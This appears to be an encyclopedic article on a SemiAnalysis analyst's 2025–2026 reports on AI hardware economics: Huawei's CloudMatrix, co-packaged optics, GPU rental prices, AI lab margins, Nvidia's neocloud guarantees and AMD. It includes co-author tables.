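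Nishball returned to export controls on 16 April, in an article with seven co-authors about a Chinese competitor to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip had a third of the speed of a Blackwell GPU. Huawei made up for this by connecting 384 of its chips, more than five times as many as in Nvidia's rack. The system could perform 300 quadrillion operations per second, almost twice as many as Nvidia's, and had 3.6 times the memory.

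The system's 16 racks span too great a distance for copper cables, so Huawei connected the chips with optical links. It used 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. The article's subtitle gives 14, probably because that figure leaves out the network that connects one CloudMatrix to another. Nvidia had announced a similar optical system in 2022, the 256-GPU version of the H100 that Patel and Nishball described in August 2023. Nvidia never put that system into production because the transceivers and extra switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

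Huawei accepted high power use in CloudMatrix, which draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack. Each Huawei chip, with its share of the network, uses about three quarters as much power as a Blackwell GPU but does a third of the computation. Nvidia's rack does 2.6 times as much computation per watt according to the article's subtitle, and 2.5 times as much according to its text.

Early news reports gave lower figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reported a 2.3-fold gap in efficiency, and Wccftech's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip Cluster “CloudMatrix” To Outperform NVIDIA’s “Blackwell” GB200* (2025) reported total power 3.9 times Nvidia's. Those two numbers are consistent with each other, so SemiAnalysis probably raised its power estimate after the article first appeared.

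Patel and colleagues thought the penalty mattered little in China, which had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. China was short of chips, for which it still depended on foreign suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC had made the great majority of the Ascend chips. Huawei had got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, before the United States restricted such sales.

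More memory was still reaching China, according to the article. The ban covered memory sold by itself but not memory inside a finished chip package, so suppliers attached memory to a cheap chip with weak solder, and Chinese buyers could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. Patel and colleagues concluded that the US government should tighten controls on memory, specialized chemicals, and chipmaking tools and their maintenance. They warned that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could otherwise greatly increase production of Huawei's chips.

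Samsung responded through Wccftech that it "strictly complies" with US export regulations. This is consistent with the article, which describes the stockpile as older than the ban and the later shipments as technically legal. Huawei later launched the system publicly and said it was running on its cloud, according to ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System*. The launch confirmed that the product existed, but not the estimates of its power use or of where its parts came from.

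### Co-authors

Nishball is credited on at least 19 articles and one webinar from June 2024 to September 2025. Patel shares all 19 articles but only three of them are by the two of them alone, compared with eight of 15 in the earlier period. These colleagues appear with Nishball at least four times:

| Co-author | Shared credits | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan Chiam | 7 | AI chips and systems |
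| Myron Xie | 6 | AI chips and high-bandwidth memory |
| Wega Chu | 6 | Server hardware and memory |
| Kimbo Chen | 5 | Chip benchmarks and GPU clouds |
| Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros | 5 | Datacenters |
| Reyk Knuhtsen | 4 | Robotics and chip benchmarks |
| Patrick Zhou | 4 | Networking |

Xie leads the firm's forecast of AI chips and their memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Myron Xie*, and Zhou describes his area as networking. The other subjects in the table come from the articles these people worked on. Chaolien Tseng shares credits with Nishball on two articles, one from July 2024 on the parts inside Nvidia's GB200 systems and one from that August on Blackwell's shipment delays. Tseng had also written about the cost of Blackwell chips with Patel and Xie.

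The true numbers may be higher, because the newsletter names only three of the export rules article's seven authors, and SemiAnalysis lists other articles from late 2024 and late 2025, including a second version of ClusterMAX, without naming their authors.

Patel is no longer always the first author. Chen and Eliahou Ontiveros are each first author of two of the 19 articles, including one on Oracle's cloud business. Nishball is listed before Zhou on the networking webinar of 9 July 2025, but the order is also alphabetical, so it may not indicate who led the work.

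## 2026: co-packaged optics, GPU rental prices and who profits from AI computing

Nishball's name comes first on three SemiAnalysis articles from 2026, all about the business of renting out GPUs. No earlier known article lists him first. His work that year began with optics, a subject he and Patel had first covered in August 2023.

### How co-packaged optics works and what it saves

On 1 January, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) and three colleagues published *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a guide to the technology and its suppliers.

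In an ordinary switch, an electrical signal travels 15 to 30 centimeters from the main chip to a transceiver at the front of the box. The signal weakens on the way, so a processor inside the transceiver has to restore it before another part, the optical engine, turns it into light. That processor can use about half of the transceiver's power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the optical engine to within a few centimeters of the chip, where the signal is still strong enough that the processor isn't needed. Most designs keep the laser in a separate plug-in unit, because lasers fail more often than the other parts.

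Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's first CPO switch uses 4 to 5 watts of optical power for every 800 gigabits per second, compared with 16 to 17 watts for a transceiver. Meta reported a similar gap for a Broadcom switch, 5.4 watts against 15.

For a whole cluster the savings are much smaller, because networking accounts for only about 9% of the power and 15% of the cost. These are the estimated savings for a cluster of GB300 NVL72 racks, the successor to the GB200 NVL72, relative to three levels of switches with ordinary transceivers:

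| Design | Network power | Cluster power | Network cost | Cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, three levels of switches | 23% | 2% | 31% | 3% |
| CPO, two levels of switches | 48% | 4% | 46% | 7% |

(The 3% looks a little low, since 31% of 15% is almost 5%.)

An operator can remove a level if each switch has enough ports. With *k* ports per switch and *L* levels, a network can connect at most

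2 × (*k* ÷ 2)^*L*

Two levels of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, while two levels of Nvidia's 512-port CPO switch can connect 131,072. Nvidia also sells an ordinary switch with 144 ports, so owners of smaller clusters can get some of this benefit without CPO.

A customer who buys cheap transceivers may save nothing on parts by switching to CPO. Filling an ordinary Nvidia switch with generic transceivers costs about $72,000. The equivalent CPO parts cost Nvidia about half as much, but at a 60% gross margin the customer would pay $80,000 to $90,000. Customers can also make many transceiver companies compete on price, whereas few companies sell CPO switches.

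Another worry is repairs, because a broken optical engine may disable a whole switch, while a technician can replace a broken transceiver in moments. Meta's tests were encouraging, with CPO ports averaging 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for transceivers. But the 15 million port-hours of testing came from only 15 switches, each with 128 ports, in a laboratory over about 11 months. Patel and colleagues wanted much larger tests in working datacenters, where dust and temperature changes could cause new problems.

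They therefore expected few customers for the first CPO switches, which serve the scale-out network between groups of GPUs. They thought CPO would matter far more in the scale-up network within a group. Each Blackwell GPU has nine times as much bandwidth there, and copper cables reach two meters at most, which limits a group to one or two racks. Optical links could join many racks. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to keep using copper in scale-up networks in 2027 and even 2028, and to adopt CPO with Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

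### The June dispute over timing

In June, SemiAnalysis told clients in a note that delays to CPO were highly likely. The journalist Tae Kim responded with *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*, which included part of an interview he had just done with Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking. Shainer said Nvidia was ready to ship and would increase production in the second half of 2026. Kim does not name the note's author, and no known source attributes it to Nishball.

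The two sides may have disagreed less than the headline implies. Shainer was describing the first switches for scale-out networks and, like the January article, expected scale-up CPO to start with Feynman. Kim does not report how long SemiAnalysis expected the delays to last, or whether they concerned scale-out or scale-up networks. Nvidia could also begin shipping on schedule but be late to reach large-volume production. Shainer, who has an interest in selling the switches, gave no number when Kim asked whether CPO would reach 10% to 20% of AI servers.

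In July, Nishball co-wrote an article predicting that AMD's upcoming MI500 would link 256 GPUs across three racks, probably with either CPO or "co-packaged copper", in which copper cables attach directly to the chip's package. The January article had called co-packaged copper much simpler to make, so CPO faces competition from improved copper connections as well as from transceivers.

### The price of renting an H100

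On 2 April SemiAnalysis launched a free index of one-year H100 rental prices with the article *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). It credits the article to Nishball, Jordan Nanos, Cheang Kang Wen, Nigel Chiang and Patel, in that order.

Each month the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and other buyers and sellers of computing. It reports the 25th to 75th percentile range of rental prices and checks this against deals, including a few it arranged itself. Arranging deals gives the firm unusually good information, but also makes it a participant in the market it measures.

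A survey is necessary because most GPU rentals are private contracts of six months or more. Public prices are mainly for on-demand rental, without a long contract, and cloud companies seldom change them. When demand rises, the companies sell out first and raise prices later.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history. The midpoints below are calculated from its ranges, which assume that the customer pays 25% in advance:

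| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The article reported that rental prices rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months, an increase of 38%. It predicted that prices would keep rising, and in April they did, but by only about 2%. It also reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before. Those renewals must have been unusually expensive, because the April midpoint was still 19% below that of late 2023.

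SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index, which combines the survey with prices it collects from cloud companies and gives hyperscalers the most weight. That index fell from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March and has since stood at $2.82. It stayed flat while the contract index rose by more than a third, so a SemiAnalysis figure for "the price of an H100" is unclear unless the index is named. The contract index is probably the better guide to what large customers pay.

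Evidence from outside the firm also points to a shortage. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) put the rental price of Blackwell GPUs at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days.

Nishball and his co-authors gave two main reasons for the shortage. People were using far more computing, especially for AI agents that write code and for generating images and video. Memory had also become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or canceled new clusters. By the time of the article, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

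### Who gains from cheaper computing

In *AI Value Capture*, published on 1 May, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) and six colleagues examined who was profiting from scarce computing. They argued that chip and power companies had taken nearly all the gains from AI between 2023 and 2025, but that AI labs were now taking them.

Their main example was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They estimated that its annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $44 billion since the start of the year, and that its gross margin on running models had risen from 38% to over 70%.

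Labs charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. On the firm's InferenceX benchmark, the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as the best H100 setup, but its total cost of ownership per GPU was about 70% higher. Each token therefore cost about a tenth as much to produce.

Customers were also paying less per token than the official prices suggest. Claude Opus cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. But coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and at least 90% of the input is text that the system has stored from an earlier step, which costs only $0.50 per million. At exactly 90%, the average price would be

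(300 × (0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $5) + $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $1.03 per million tokens.

Nishball and colleagues put the actual figure at $0.99. They thought users still gained a great deal at this price, because a few dollars of tokens could replace work that had cost thousands. SemiAnalysis was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year.

Cloud companies also gained from higher GPU rental prices, and memory makers from a sixfold rise in memory prices, so the claim that labs were capturing "all the value" is an exaggeration. Nvidia and TSMC had raised their prices little despite the shortage, but Nvidia was still aiming for a gross margin of around 75% on its systems.

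Nishball and colleagues estimated how much more Nvidia could charge for its Rubin system, the VR NVL72, by calculating the lowest and highest plausible rents. The lowest is the rent at which a neocloud would still build a cluster. At Nvidia's current system price, a neocloud would need $4.92 per GPU-hour on a five-year contract to earn 15.6% a year, the return on a typical GB300 project.

The highest is the price at which customers would do just as well with the older GB300. That costs them about $0.70 an hour per petaflop, a quadrillion operations per second. Rubin's advertised speed is 17.5 petaflops, so the limit is

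17.5 × $0.70 = $12.25 per GPU-hour.

Nvidia, the neocloud and the customer can divide the gap between $4.92 and $12.25 among themselves. If the rent stays near the minimum, customers pay 60% less per petaflop than on the GB300 and keep most of the gain. If the neocloud charges $8.00, it can earn 38% a year. Nvidia could also raise its system price by about 40%, and customers would still get cheaper computing than before.

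The upper limit is probably too high because it assumes that GB300 rental prices will stay the same after Rubin arrives, when a large supply of faster chips should lower them. The limit also relies on advertised speed, although the authors expected Rubin's advantage in running models to be even larger.

Nishball and colleagues suggested that Nvidia was holding back on price increases to avoid antitrust trouble and to discourage customers from switching to other chips. They predicted that it would eventually charge more, most easily for Rubin's memory, which comes in separate modules and can have its own price. They thought TSMC was more likely to ask for long contracts and advance payments than for much higher prices.

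They also expected labs' margins to keep rising. Competition normally reduces margins, but they argued that no lab had enough computing capacity to serve the whole market and that free models were still noticeably worse for office work. A headline on SemiAnalysis's site that summer put Anthropic's third-quarter profit at more than $1 billion. That figure fits the prediction, though both come from SemiAnalysis.

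### Nvidia's guarantees to neoclouds

On 6 July, in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang, Fong and five colleagues (2026) described a way for Nvidia to collect some of this money without raising its prices. They forecast that AI companies would owe more than $7 trillion by 2029, and argued that financing had become one of the main limits on growth, as datacenters had been in 2025 and chips in early 2026.

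Lenders usually finance a neocloud only if a hyperscaler has promised to pay for its GPUs for five years. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan backed by Meta, but about 10% on bonds without such backing. This requirement leaves few GPUs for startups, which want shorter contracts and lack strong credit ratings.

Nvidia has therefore begun to offer the promise itself. For about six years, it guarantees to rent the GPUs at an agreed minimum price if nobody else will. In return, it takes a share of any rent above the minimum. In one example, a neocloud rents out GB300s for $6.75 an hour in the first year, with a guaranteed minimum of $3.68, and Nvidia's share of the excess is 40%:

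($6.75 − $3.68) × 40% ≈ $1.23 for Nvidia, leaving $5.52 for the neocloud.

With the guarantee, the neocloud's modeled return is 25.4% a year. It would be 40.7% without the guarantee, if the neocloud could borrow the money at all. If Nvidia has to rent the GPUs itself, the return is about zero, but the rent still covers the loan payments, which is what lenders care about.

Nvidia would be most likely to owe money on these guarantees when GPU demand was weak, and so when its chip sales were also falling. The plan makes loans safer for lenders by moving much of the risk of a downturn to Nvidia.

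### The cluster-cost study for Nebius

*Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, from the neocloud Nebius, presents a study it commissioned from SemiAnalysis. WWT, a Nebius partner, dates it to February 2026. The study compared the cost of training a large language model, doing research on models that handle several kinds of data, and running finished models for users. Nebius was cheapest in all three cases. At equal prices per GPU-hour, Amazon's cloud cost 9% more than Nebius, and providers rated Silver by ClusterMAX cost 4% to 8% more. At actual market prices, Amazon cost up to 113% more.

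There is no evidence that Nishball worked on the study. Nebius names no authors, and Nanos explained the method in Nebius' May webinar, *Calculating the total cost of a GPU cluster* (2026).

On 20 April, SemiAnalysis published a very similar comparison, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan, Cheang and two others, 2026). It combined Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe into a typical "Gold" provider. The free part of the article does not mention that Nebius had paid for a study of the same question.

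The results depend heavily on assumptions. For a training cluster of 5,184 GPUs at $4 an hour each, hyperscalers came out 10% more expensive than the Gold provider, and Silver providers came out 15% more expensive. Nanos and colleagues assumed that customers of a hyperscaler would need a month of paid setup, and that Silver providers would have more failures and take an hour instead of 15 minutes to notice them.

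They also assumed that the Gold customer used commercial software that keeps a training job running after a failure, while the Silver customer restarted from a saved copy. The Silver customer could presumably buy the same software, so some of the difference isn't due to the provider. For finished models running on single servers, where failures matter less, Nanos and colleagues estimated a difference of less than 1% between Gold and Silver providers at equal GPU prices. The firm released its calculator for free, so readers can change the assumptions.

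### A better opinion of AMD

On 25 July, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) and nine colleagues wrote about AMD again in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, and developers' reliance on it makes Nvidia hard to replace. According to the article, SemiAnalysis had at first given AMD no chance of catching up. The firm became more hopeful in April 2025, when Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) and two others published *AMD 2.0*. Shan and colleagues now saw "a great chance of success" if AMD could solve two problems.

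One is Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system. Its MI455X chip has a slightly higher advertised speed than Rubin, at 20 petaflops, and 432 gigabytes of fast memory to Rubin's 288. But signals between the chips fade so much that each rack needs more than 550 extra parts to restore them. Helios also uses a type of internal cable that caused so much trouble in the GB200 that Nvidia designed Rubin without it. Shan and colleagues reported that production was increasing slowly because of these problems.

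AMD had denied an earlier SemiAnalysis report of delays and insisted that Helios was on schedule for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. AMD launched the system in July (AMD, 2026), but the dispute was over how many racks it could build, which the launch does not show.

AMD also has too few GPUs for its own programmers. One engineer may now run dozens of AI agents at once, and each agent needs GPUs to test its code. AMD had less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for this work, and its managers kept moving clusters away from the teams that used them.

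Customers were nonetheless returning to AMD. Anthropic planned to install two gigawatts of AMD chips, and Microsoft was buying from AMD again after skipping two generations. OpenAI and Meta had especially good terms. If they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, they receive AMD stock worth about 105% of what they paid. AMD's other shareholders would bear much of that cost, so these orders are weaker evidence of the chips' quality than ordinary sales.

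### Co-authors

Nishball has at least ten bylines in 2026. Besides the articles above, SemiAnalysis credits him on pieces about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the second version of InferenceX, the design of Rubin, Nvidia's plans for running models, and the year's main conference on chip circuits. These colleagues share at least three of the ten, or are new co-authors with two:

| Co-author | Shared bylines | Main subjects |
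|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel | 8 | Most of the firm's subjects |
| Cheang Kang Wen | 5 | Cost and financing of GPU clouds |
| Myron Xie | 4 | AI chips and memory |
| Jordan Nanos | 3 | GPU clouds and their ratings |
| Gerald Wong | 3 | Chip design |
| Clara Ee | 3 | AI chips and systems |
| Bryan Shan | 2 | Chip benchmarks and AMD's software |

The subjects come from the articles these people worked on. Shan, for example, also worked with Ibarra, Quilici and four others on *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), a September test of Google's AI chips. Cheang co-wrote all three articles that list Nishball first. Patel is first author of only three of the ten articles. The newsletter displays three names for each of the two July articles, and his is not among them.

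These counts are minimums because the newsletter displays only three names for four of the ten articles, and SemiAnalysis's list of its 81 articles from 2026 doesn't name authors. Nishball's latest known byline is on the AMD article of 25 July.
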